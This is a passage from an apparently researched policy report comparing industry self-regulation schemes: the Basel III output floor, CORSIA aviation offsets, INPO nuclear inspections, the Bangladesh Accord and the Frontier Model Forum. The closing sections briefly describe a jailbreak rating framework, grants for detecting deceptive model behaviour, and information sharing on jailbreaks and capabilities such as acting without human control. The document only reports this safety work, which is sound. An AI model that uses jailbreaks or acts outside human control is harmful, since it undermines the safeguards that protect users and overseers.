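Basel II included some protection against low estimates from the start. Under the Basel Committee's 2004 text, banks on the advanced approach at first had to hold at least 90% of the capital that the 1988 accord would have required, and 80% a year later. The Committee was prepared to keep these floors beyond 2009, but expected comparisons with the old accord to become increasingly impractical.

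The Committee included a lasting version, called the "output floor", in reforms it published in December 2017 as part of the later accord, Basel III. A bank's models cannot reduce its requirement below 72.5% of what the current standardised approach would produce. The floor applies to the bank's total, not to each loan. If all of a bank's loans were like the one in the example and had a standard weight of 100%, the standardised approach would require $8 million per loan, so the floor would be $5.8 million per loan. A bank that estimated the probability of default at 0.5% would then have to hold $5.8 million per loan instead of $5.57 million. A bank that estimated it at 0.1% would also have to hold $5.8 million.

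The floor therefore limits what a bank can gain from a low estimate, but doesn't make the estimate more accurate. In this example, a bank whose true figure was 1% could still save about $1.6 million per loan by reporting 0.5%, but would gain nothing by going lower. A bank whose loans really are very safe must also hold more capital than their risk would justify, which partly restores the old incentive to make riskier loans. Committee figures reported in Risk.net's *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* suggested that the floor would constrain only about a quarter of banks by 2028, compared with 6% at the end of 2021.

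Adoption has been slow. The reforms were due to start in January 2022, but the Committee postponed them by a year because of Covid-19. It also allowed five years to phase in the floor. By May 2025, about 70% of the Committee's member jurisdictions had adopted the standards or would do so shortly, according to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*. The European Union's package took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Regnology's *Basel III finalization Basel IV*.

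Britain published its final rules in January 2026. The authorities had pushed the start date back by a year, to 1 January 2027, to see what the United States would do. The floor will apply in full from 2030, according to KPMG's *Basel 3.1*.

American regulators first proposed their version in 2023, and banks objected strongly. According to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), regulators withdrew it in March 2026 and issued a new one. Separately, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 already stops large American banks from using their models to go below the standard requirement. A country can put off an international standard far more easily than a bank can ignore its own country's law. The new American proposal has no implementation deadline, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, reported that without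 one, banks' risk teams would struggle to get the resources to start preparing.

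## CORSIA: an aviation climate scheme whose baseline moved

CORSIA, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation, makes airlines pay for climate projects elsewhere when emissions from international flights rise above a set level. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, adopted it in 2016. With Responsible Care and Basel II, it is unclear whether a weak scheme displaced a stronger rule. The evidence is better for CORSIA, because the European Union had already passed a stronger rule and then suspended much of it while ICAO's members negotiated.

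### The European law that came first

The EU's carbon market, the Emissions Trading System, sets a declining limit on emissions from the industries it covers. Airlines in the system must buy an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU decided in 2008 to include aviation, and according to GreenAir News, the law was meant to cover all international flights to and from Europe. A Chinese airline flying from Beijing to Frankfurt would have had to buy allowances for the flight.

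China and the United States objected to Europe charging their airlines without their consent. In 2012 the EU agreed to "stop the clock", temporarily exempting flights to and from countries outside Europe. *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy* (Brazzola, 2026) describes the exemption as conditional on ICAO developing a global solution. ICAO adopted CORSIA in 2016. The exemption is still in place and expires on 31 December 2026.

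Airlines wanted one global measure in place of regional ones. ICAO's *Resolution A42-22*, the current text of the scheme, notes the industry's support for a single scheme "as opposed to a patchwork of State and regional MBMs" (market-based measures). It also declares CORSIA the only global market-based measure for international flights. The airlines have a fair point, since two regions could otherwise charge them for the same tonne of emissions, but they also have every reason to want the single scheme to be as cheap as possible.

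### How the baseline decides what an airline owes

An offset is a credit for a tonne of emissions that a project in another industry has avoided or removed, for example by repairing methane leaks. The airline that buys the credit emits as much as before. The purchase helps the climate only if the project would not have happened anyway and nobody else counts the same tonne.

CORSIA requires credits only for growth above a baseline. Until 2032, the rule is:

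credits owed = A × (S − B) / S

A is the airline's own emissions that year, S is the total from all airlines on the routes the scheme covers, and B is the baseline. If S is below B, no airline owes anything. Every airline pays for the same share of its emissions, whether it is growing or shrinking. From 2033, 15% of the calculation will depend on the airline's own growth.

Under the original design, the baseline was the average of emissions in 2019 and 2020. ICAO has changed it twice. To see what the changes did, suppose that the covered routes produced 100 million tonnes in 2019, 40 million in 2020 because of the pandemic, 80 million in 2022 and 105 million in 2024. (These are invented figures that keep the arithmetic simple.) An airline that emits 1 million tonnes a year would then owe:

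| Baseline | Level | Credits owed for 2022 | Credits owed for 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 2019 and 2020 (original design) | 70 million tonnes | 125,000 | 333,000 |
| 2019 alone (in force for 2021–2023) | 100 million tonnes | 0 | 48,000 |
| 85% of 2019 (in force from 2024) | 85 million tonnes | 0 | 190,000 |

With 2019 as the baseline, airlines did not have to offset any emissions until their combined total exceeded the level before the pandemic. That did not happen in the pilot phase, from 2021 to 2023, so they bought no credits for those years.

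### Two changes of baseline

The airlines' trade association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), asked for the first change. In May 2020 it estimated that the change could save $15 billion, according to S&P Global. The EU's member states backed the change on 9 June, and ICAO's governing council agreed to it on 30 June. Agence Europe's *CORSIA EU takes a position in favour of 2019 as baseline period* reported a warning that airlines would probably have no obligations until 2023 or even 2025.

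ICAO (2020) argued that the original formula would make airlines offset more while they were flying less, which its members had not intended in 2016. The argument is strong, because if 2020 had been a normal year with emissions of, say, 104 million tonnes, the original baseline in the example would have been 102 million and the airline would have owed nothing for 2022 either.

The way ICAO made the change is more worrying. The scheme still has a clause to protect aviation from an "inappropriate economic burden", which the council used to give airlines relief within weeks. Tightening the scheme normally requires a review, held every three years, and then a decision by the full Assembly of member states.

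The Assembly made the second change in 2022, when it set the baseline at 85% of 2019 emissions from 2024. PAX International's *Net zero CO2 emissions by 2050 named a top priority at ICAO* (2022) described this as an increase in ambition. *UN body ICAO hails empty goal and cheap offsetting scheme*, from the campaign group Transport & Environment, called it a "watering down" and calculated that offsets would add €1.70 to a ticket from Europe to the United States, compared with €2.40 to New York under the original formula.

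They were comparing the new baseline with different things. It is stricter than 2019 alone but looser than the original formula with the real figures for 2020. It is also stricter than what governments could have expected in 2016. In the example, a normal 2020 would have left the airline owing about 29,000 credits for 2024, not 190,000. The change in baseline therefore doesn't prove that the industry weakened the scheme.

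The sequence of events in 2020 does not prove capture either. IATA asked for a change worth billions and got it six weeks later, which is the kind of deliberate industry action that Carpenter and Moss look for. But they also require evidence that this action changed the outcome, and European governments supported the same change and ICAO had a defensible reason for it.

### What the scheme has done for emissions

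CORSIA has done very little so far. The first real offsetting obligations are for 2024 to 2026, and airlines have until January 2028 to meet them by buying and cancelling credits. ATC News' *CORSIA* (2026) reports IATA's latest estimate of the total obligation, 169.5 to 214.8 million tonnes. IATA also expects the scheme to have "mitigated" about 200 million tonnes by the end of 2026, according to Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026). That is roughly the amount airlines will have to offset for the period, and most of the credits don't exist yet. The supply covers at most a quarter of the need, according to *Corsia-Pflicht*, a report on the German aviation site airliners.de.

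Independent assessments of the design are mostly negative. Brazzola, at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, considers the baseline incompatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C and notes that the scheme covers only about 60% of international aviation emissions. Credits cost about $10 to $22 per tonne, which is always less than the extra cost of sustainable fuel, while a European allowance costs €66 to €93. For 2024, the airline in the example would pay $1.9 million to $4.2 million for its 190,000 credits, compared with €66 million to €93 million if all its flights were in the European carbon market.

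ICAO's own analysts expect international emissions to keep growing above the baseline because some states don't take part, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Commission had hired the consultancy Ricardo to study CORSIA for its 2026 review, but Ricardo's report was still unpublished in July. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) says CORSIA "has not been sufficiently strengthened yet". These are judgements about rules and forecasts, and nobody can measure the effect of the offsets until airlines have bought them.

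The quality of the credits is also disputed. Transport & Environment's *Flying blind* states that most of those now available come from accounting adjustments that a UN review team did not regard as real reductions. The group has a stake in the dispute because it campaigns for the European carbon market to replace CORSIA on flights from Europe, but Brazzola also describes the quality of many credits as contested.

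The EU planned stricter rules for the credits its airlines may use. In April 2026, Argus Media reported that only one batch of 500,000 credits, from a methane project in Uzbekistan, would fully qualify. By July the EU had relaxed the rules for the first phase and kept the stricter ones for later, according to S&P Global (2026). IATA had asked the EU not to add restrictions, but the shortage alone may have been enough reason to relax the rules, since the stricter ones would have left European airlines with almost no credits to buy.

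Monitoring is a stronger part of the scheme. Airlines report their emissions to a national authority every year, under common rules that include verification. Responsible Care had nothing comparable for its first decade. But accurate fuel figures cannot make up for a lenient baseline or worthless credits.

### Did CORSIA displace the European law?

When the EU last renewed the exemption for long-haul flights, it required the Commission to assess by July 2026 whether CORSIA was in line with the Paris Agreement and whether participating countries accounted for more than 70% of international aviation emissions. If the finding was negative, the Commission would have to propose charging flights that leave Europe "as appropriate", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*. Lecca (2026) reported in *UN aviation agency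 urges EU not to expand ETS to international flights* that ICAO wrote to the Commission's president in May, urging it not to extend the charge to all departing flights.

The Commission published a negative finding on 17 July, but it proposed to charge only flights to destinations within 5,000 kilometres of the centre of the EU, starting in 2029. Airlines could deduct what they pay under CORSIA. GreenAir News worked out that flights from Frankfurt to Istanbul and Dubai would be included, while those to the United States, China, India and Brazil would stay exempt. Transport & Environment estimated that the change would bring about 21 million tonnes of emissions a year under the charge, compared with about 80 million if all departing flights were charged, according to Brazzola.

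The European Parliament and member states still have to agree, and the EU aims for them to do so in early 2027, after the exemption has expired. In June the industry alliance Destination 2050 warned that expiry would extend the charge automatically, and urged the Commission not to let the exemption lapse during the negotiations.

Campaigners see this as displacement. The SASHA Coalition's *EU ETS proposal* argues that the promise of CORSIA has justified European restraint for more than a decade. The case for displacement is unusually strong because the stricter rule was already law, whereas the British AI law that the Seoul commitments might have displaced was only a manifesto promise. Transport & Environment estimates that exemptions saved airlines €8.5 billion in carbon costs in 2025.

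However, CORSIA did not exist in 2012. Pressure from China and the United States forced the EU to retreat, and the prospect of a global scheme gave it an acceptable reason to do so. CORSIA's own influence is easier to see later. In a note published by the Council of the EU (2026), several member states defended the division of flights between the two schemes as "a carefully calibrated balance". ICAO objected that the Commission's proposal was inconsistent with CORSIA's objective.

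CORSIA therefore probably prolonged the EU's retreat, though it did not cause it. The EU might have kept long-haul flights exempt even without CORSIA. The Commission found the scheme inadequate, yet its new proposal still avoids American and Chinese routes, which suggests that fear of retaliation matters a good deal on its own.

Airlines have played a mixed part in this. Brazzola writes that EasyJet and Ryanair once supported a wider European charge but have since changed their minds. Brazzola also thinks the industry used to regard CORSIA as inadequate and now calls for strengthening it to keep the European charge off international flights. That may be true of some European airlines, but the industry as a whole had backed the scheme for years. In a paper for ICAO's 2022 Assembly, it expressed strong support for CORSIA and thanked the council for the 2020 change.

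### Can a weak global scheme tighten later?

The best defence of CORSIA is that a modest scheme can bring in states that would reject a strict one, and that its members can tighten it once they are used to it. Passengers can avoid a regional charge by changing planes in Istanbul instead of Frankfurt, and countries whose airlines have to pay the charge may retaliate.

The first half of this argument has held up fairly well. Although joining was voluntary, the number of participating states rose from 88 in 2021 to 130 in 2026. From 2027, participation is compulsory for states with a large share of international air traffic, with exceptions for the least developed, small island and landlocked developing countries. IATA expects CORSIA to cover about 85% of emissions from then on.

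That forecast depends on large states doing what they agreed to do. The scheme covers a flight only if the countries at both ends take part, and Brazil, China, India and Russia have stayed out of the voluntary phases. ICAO relies on each state to enforce the scheme through its own law. According to Transport & Environment, neither China nor the United States has put the scheme into national law.

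There is less evidence for the second half. In 2022, ICAO's members did set a tighter baseline than the temporary one. ICAO says a periodic review at the 2025 Assembly found the scheme "on track". China proposed revising the baseline, but the Assembly kept it at 85%. Brazzola thinks the present compromise is close to the most that ICAO's members will accept.

Much of the pressure to do more has come from the European law. ICAO adopted CORSIA while the EU was holding its charge on foreign flights in reserve, and airlines now call for a stronger CORSIA as the alternative to a wider European charge. If the EU gave up that option for good, ICAO's members would have less reason to tighten CORSIA. The Commission's proposal keeps the option open by scheduling another assessment for 2032. If CORSIA is working well by then, the EU would again charge mainly flights within Europe. If not, the Commission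 "may consider" charging all departing flights.

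## Two industry schemes with inspectors and costly exit

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects American nuclear power plants. The Bangladesh Accord was a 2013 contract between clothing brands and trade unions on factory safety. Both got companies to do expensive things they had been putting off. Companies paid for both schemes and helped run them, as chemical companies did with Responsible Care, but no single company controlled the inspectors, and a member that ignored them could lose its insurance or be taken before a tribunal.

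### How INPO inspects a plant

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict federal standards, but it also told the industry to set and police its own. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history based on well over a hundred interviews, that each utility had until then behaved like an "independent barony". They united because an accident at the worst-run plant could discredit all the others. Chemical companies had the same reason to cooperate after Bhopal, but they gave their industry body far less power over its members than the utilities gave INPO.

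*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the report of the US commission on the 2010 BP oil spill, describes INPO's methods in detail because the commission wanted oil companies to learn from them. At the time, INPO sent a team of about 20 to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two on the report. They watched how people worked, including how operators handled simulator exercises, and avoided checklists, which INPO thought would encourage box-ticking.

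INPO grades each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. In 2010, about 40% of plants had a 1, another 40 to 50% had a 2, and the rest had a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president shows the utilities' chief executives every plant's grade in a private room, and anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. Michael Morris, the chairman of a company with both nuclear and coal plants, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that he always knew what was going on at his two reactors but was less sure about two of his coal-fired units.

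The grades also affect insurance. Utilities insure their plants against damage and interruptions with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an industry-owned mutual company. The insurer reviews INPO's grades at least once a year and charges less to cover plants with better grades. No utility had tried to leave INPO by 2010, but one that did would have to show the insurer how it would get equally good oversight, and might well lose its cover.

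INPO had about 400 employees that year, including some 60 on long-term loan, and a budget of $99 million, or slightly less than $1 million per reactor. It spent $113 million in 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Institute Of Nuclear Power Operations*. Utilities fund INPO according to how many reactors they own. This funding lets INPO match industry salaries and hire people who know as much as those they inspect, which government agencies often struggle to do.

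### The sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

INPO owes much of its reputation for toughness to Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran and co-owned with other utilities. By the oil spill commission's account, INPO reported serious problems there from 1984 onwards, which prompted the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to close the plant. Several top executives then lost their jobs because of INPO's harsh criticism of the management.

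A confidential letter makes INPO look less powerful. INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent it to the utility's board in January 1988, and a senior executive at the utility forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988). According to Pate, inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a 5, and Pate warned the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The managers became defensive. After an inspection in October 1986, the grade improved to a 4.

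On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Witnesses interviewed for the utility's own investigation said that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights in the control room, and that everyone in the room had once been asleep. The whistle-blowers were six General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make the operators more professional. They told the utility's managers first, and went to the NRC when that achieved nothing. Pate does not credit INPO's inspectors with exposing the problem.

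The oil spill commission also writes that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. That may have become the practice later, but Peach Bottom stayed open for more than a year after it first received a 5.

INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. The utility blamed the operators, but INPO insisted that head office was mainly at fault. Pate complained that nobody there seemed to have been held accountable, and asked the utility to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the heads of the NRC. Everyone who could hurt the utility would then know about INPO's findings. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC's fine, the largest in its history, was only $1.25 million.

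INPO could therefore recognise bad management years before the regulator acted, but it could not make the utility change, and it took a public agency with legal power to close the plant.

### Does INPO make plants safer?

The oil spill commission reports that American nuclear plants became more efficient and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns after 1979. But federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island. Every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members the way King and Lenox did for chemical companies.

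*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology model, according to which INPO reduced unexpected shutdowns and increased time at full power. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Utilities thus had a commercial reason to follow INPO's advice, much as chemical companies could save money by preventing accidents. INPO's record is weaker evidence on whether such a scheme could make companies accept a pure loss.

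Secrecy is the most common complaint about INPO. It shows its grades only to chief executives, site managers and the insurer, though it meets the NRC four times a year and informs the agency of serious problems at particular plants. Managers may well speak more freely to inspectors whose reports stay private, but people who live near a plant cannot find out its grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has also said some inspections lacked rigour and asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

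For most of its history, INPO supplemented federal regulation rather than replacing it, but that may be changing. The NRC has left some of the oversight of training programmes to INPO, and its chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has defended plans to cut back NRC inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. INPO would then be displacing federal regulation, even though the threat of federal action is part of what made utilities listen to it.

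New reactor companies may also weaken INPO by not joining, since membership is voluntary. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. In July, the nuclear developer TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*). Insurers may persuade more companies to join, because they use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

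### The international association

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in 1989, organises similar inspections around the world. Every company that operates a nuclear power plant is a member, according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*. Members included the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese plant where a tsunami caused three reactors to melt down in 2011. WANO's members then voted in Shenzhen to strengthen the association.

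One criticism was that WANO did not visit plants often enough. It now reviews each member's plants every four years, with a follow-up after two, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Its twelve reform projects also covered reviews of head offices, early warning of accidents, and transparency. NucNet reported WANO's own count of about 6,000 safety improvements by members after Fukushima, but that count does not measure how much safer the plants became.

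WANO's inspectors now take a plant's design into account, but they still do not evaluate it or recommend changes to it. That is a serious limit, because the flooding of Fukushima's backup power was a failure of design as well as of operation. WANO also works across many countries with no single regulator behind it, so what happens when a member ignores its advice depends on the country.

### How the Bangladesh Accord worked

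On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 people, most of whom made clothes for foreign brands. Within weeks, about 40 brands and retailers signed the Accord with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. The number of brands reached 220 by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

The contract itself, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), gave the brands and the unions equal numbers of seats on a steering committee. A representative of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, took the chair. The committee appointed a safety inspector who could not work for any brand, union or factory. It had no right to interfere with the inspections or the publication of reports unless the inspector was clearly corrupt or incompetent. The process went as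 follows:

1. The inspector's engineers visited a factory and reported within two weeks to its managers, its workers' representatives and the brands.
2. Within six weeks, the inspector published the report with any plan for repairs.
3. Brands that bought from the factory had to make it carry out the repairs by fixed dates. They also had to agree prices that let it afford the work, or help in another way, such as with a loan.
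4. If the factory refused, the brands had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.
5. If a brand failed to do its part, the unions could complain to the committee and then take the brand to binding arbitration. A court in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

The brands paid for all this in proportion to how much they produced in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. The public could see a list of all the factories, but in one concession to the brands, the list didn't show which brand bought from which factory.

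By 2017, engineers had inspected 1,800 factories and made 7,000 follow-up visits, according to IndustriALL, one of the two global federations. They had identified 118,500 hazards. *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) reports that 50 buildings were dangerous enough to be temporarily evacuated, and that the Accord's brands had to stop buying from 96 factories. The American version of Responsible Care, by contrast, never expelled anyone.

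WSR Network's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2020) reports that factories had fixed 90% of the original hazards by October 2018. That figure includes repairs that factories had reported but engineers had not yet checked. More than five years after the collapse, only a little over 470 factories had finished every repair. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, contrasted the Accord's progress with that of factories under government inspection, and could find no information on 52 of the government-inspected factories. The comparison probably makes the Accord look somewhat more effective than it was, since factories that supply large foreign brands may find repairs easier to afford.

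Anner attributes the Accord's success to its binding terms, the power it gave workers' representatives, and the duty it placed on brands to drop unsafe suppliers. The success was narrow, since brands continued to press their suppliers for lower prices, and from late 2014 the government rejected more applications to register new unions.

### Two brands go to arbitration

In 2016, the unions brought cases under the contract against two brands, alleging that they had not made their suppliers repair hazards on time or ensured that the suppliers could pay for the work. In September 2017, the tribunal ruled that it could hear both cases, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). It also ordered that the brands' names stay secret.

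Both brands settled before the main hearing, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. The second agreed to pay $2.3 million, according to LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018). The unions said the settlements would secure repairs at more than 200 factories. By June 2018 both brands had met the terms of their settlements.

The settlements are good evidence that the contract could make a reluctant company pay. But the tribunal never decided whether either brand had broken the contract, so the unions had no ruling to use against other brands. Enforcement was also slow and depended on luck. The cases took about 18 months to settle, and IndustriALL acknowledges that the unions managed them only because an American law firm represented them for free.

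### Who should run the inspections?

The first term of the Accord, a foreign scheme that inspected Bangladeshi factories, ended in May 2018. Over 190 brands signed up for another three years. The new contract allowed an earlier handover to a national regulator, but only if the brands, the unions, the ILO, the government and the factory owners' association all agreed that the regulator was ready. The brands and unions said they would hand over the work once a credible national agency existed, and labour groups argued that the state was not yet ready.

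In June 2020, the RMG Sustainability Council, a compromise body run jointly by brands, unions and Bangladeshi factory owners, took over the inspections. This gave the owners a share of control over the people who inspect their buildings, which they did not have under the 2013 contract. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this would be capture only if the owners had used their position to soften the inspections, and the change of control alone does not prove that they did.

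The contract between brands and unions remains legally binding. The current version took effect in November 2023 for three years and renews automatically for three more. It had 300 signatory brands and retailers by September 2026, more than the 2013 Accord had in its early years.

### Conditions for a scheme that constrains its members

INPO and the Accord shared three useful features. Their inspectors could enter a site and reach a verdict that its owner could not veto. Members paid for the inspections under a fixed formula, so a company could not punish a harsh report by cutting its contribution. Parties other than the scheme's managers could penalize a member for ignoring it. These were the insurer and the NRC in the nuclear case, and the unions and an arbitration tribunal in Bangladesh. This fits King's argument about industry codes, that impartial checks need outside power to back them.

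Both schemes also began after a disaster. Campaign groups had signed a memorandum on fire and building safety in Bangladesh in March 2012, but dozens of brands accepted a binding contract only after the collapse of Rana Plaza. That is discouraging for an industry that hopes to act before its first catastrophe. A disaster is not enough to produce such a scheme, either, since Bhopal led to a chemical industry code without penalties.

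Of the two schemes, only INPO had a government regulator that could close a member's plant. FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator, similarly has a federal agency above it. Every company in the industry was a member of INPO, and their chief executives had to look at each other's grades. Only the Accord published its inspection reports and gave unions, representing the workers it was meant to protect, as many votes as companies.

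Utility executives control INPO's board, so industry control does not by itself prevent a scheme from enforcing its standards. The Accord managed without a strong state regulator, but its members had signed a contract that others could enforce in court. When the oil spill commission considered an INPO for offshore drilling, it wanted the new body to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, because it thought an organisation that had long lobbied against stricter safety rules could not credibly police its own members.

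## The Frontier Model Forum: members, money and output

The Frontier Model Forum has six members, a small budget and no inspectors. It publishes guidance on managing severe risks, gives grants to researchers, and runs a confidential channel for members to warn each other about attacks on their models.

### Members and the board

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul commitments, according to the list of announcements in the Forum's *Publications*. All six companies signed the commitments, as did fourteen others that are not Forum members. The Forum still had the same six members in June 2026, when its executive director listed them for a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026).

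The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out three criteria for joining:

- The company can develop or deploy frontier models at scale.
- It has a record of safety work. It must publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models, publish its guidelines for evaluating and limiting them, support outside research, and show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release.
- It will take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years.

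For this purpose, a frontier model is one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore be almost a year behind the leaders and still qualify.

These criteria should keep out companies that do no safety work, whereas Responsible Care let laggards in. But like the audits that Responsible Care introduced later, they test whether a company has a safety process, not how much risk its models pose. The Forum does not name the people who decide on applications. Since the members control its board, an applicant probably needs the approval of its competitors.

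Each voting member appoints one director. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists a board of one official from each of the six companies, at least four of whom work in policy or public affairs. INPO, by contrast, answers to utility executives who run nuclear plants. In September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still described its board as representatives of its members. In its first tax return, which the website Siviq republishes, the Forum counted four of its five directors at the time as independent. All four worked for member companies, but the American tax authority uses "independent" to mean that a director has no significant financial dealings with the organisation itself.

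The founders also planned to hear from outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, an early web page, promised an advisory board with a "diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" within months, but neither the annual report nor the Forum's current description of its governance mentions one. Nobody on the Forum's board represents the people a dangerous model might harm, whereas unions had as many seats as brands on the Bangladesh Accord's committee.

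### A budget of $3 million

The Forum took in $2 million in its financial year 2024 and $3 million in 2025. Almost all of the 2024 income was membership dues. If members pay equal fees, both totals are consistent with $500,000 per company, from four companies in 2024 and six in 2025.

The tax return shows that the Forum spent about $1 million in its first year, including $402,000 on staff, $202,000 on lawyers and $165,000 on advertising. It hired Meserole in October 2023 and its next employee in March 2024. According to the annual report, between 55% and 61% of its spending in the two financial years went on programmes, and most of the rest on administration.

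These are tiny sums for the companies involved. Microsoft spent about $32.5 billion on research and development in the year to June 2025, according to its annual report, so it spends the equivalent of the Forum's annual revenue on R&D in less than an hour. INPO spent $113 million in 2024, about 38 times the Forum's revenue, to oversee a far smaller industry.

The accounts understate the work that goes into the Forum, because its members' security experts help write its guidance. A group that mainly holds meetings and publishes papers may not need much more than $3 million a year, but that would not pay for anything like INPO's inspections.

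### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum has had more money for grants than for its own operations. In late 2023, the four founders and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, set up the AI Safety Fund with $12 million. In its first round of grants, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work such as testing models for dangerous biological knowledge and detecting deceptive behaviour. In the second, in November 2025, it gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on areas including cybersecurity and AI agents.

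One grant helped SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, develop the Virology Capabilities Test. It has 322 questions, with photographs and microscope images, about practical problems in virus research. A model that answers them well could help someone through the difficult parts of a dangerous experiment. The test is one of the Forum's most valuable contributions because regulators and academics can use it as well as companies. A government with access to a model can run the test itself instead of taking the developer's word. Another grant recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. When the annual report came out, it was still waiting for a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

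The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund until 2025. It announced in June that year that it was closing, and the Forum took over. Researchers who want the fund's money to test frontier models must therefore apply to a body whose board is made up of the companies that build them. Meridian's closure made some change necessary, so the takeover is poor evidence that the companies wanted more control. Fairly little money is also involved now, since less than $3 million can be left after two rounds of grants. But if members put more in, an outside manager would make the results easier to trust.

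### Guidance that members can ignore

By September 2026 the Forum had published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports. Many cover the safety frameworks that the Seoul signatories had promised to publish before the French summit of February 2025. The Forum published a brief on the components of a framework in November 2024 and one on thresholds on 7 February 2025, just before the summit. Technical reports on thresholds, testing, safeguards and outside assessments followed between April and August 2025.

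The Frontier Model Forum's May 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds shows how it handles a question on which a regulator would set a rule. In its annual report, the Forum says the brief highlights an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold, the point at which a model's biological capabilities "may require" further assessment or stronger safeguards. That wording leaves each company free to decide whether its model's capabilities require either.

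A shared threshold is still useful because it lets outsiders compare the companies' safety frameworks and notice when one company departs from it. But six competitors are unlikely to agree on a threshold stricter than the most reluctant of them will accept. Basel II involved a similar tension, although officials fixed the formula and banks could not opt out of it.

Another brief, from March 2025, proposes what information about biological safety tests companies should make public, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. Some secrecy makes sense, since detailed results could show an attacker which model to use and what to ask it. But a company can also cite this risk to withhold results that are merely embarrassing, and the proposal reflects the thinking of the companies that would do the withholding.

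The Forum's latest framework, from November 2026, is more concrete. It rates jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, when attackers could use them for hacking. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compared it with CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, an assessor scores a jailbreak on four things:

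1. how much capability it adds
2. how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks
3. how easy it is to use
4. how easy it is to discover

The Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and outsiders can comment until 21 December 2026. If the ratings prove consistent, a researcher could use them to show that a company had left a serious jailbreak unfixed. The announcement does not set a score at which a company must fix or disclose a jailbreak. It quotes officials from every member except Meta, but that alone does not show that Meta objects.

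The Forum's list of publications contains no assessment of whether any member follows its guidance.

### What members tell each other

In March 2025, the members signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* divides this information into three categories. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak. Information about threats covers attempts to break into or manipulate a model and who is behind them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a chemical weapon or acting without human control.

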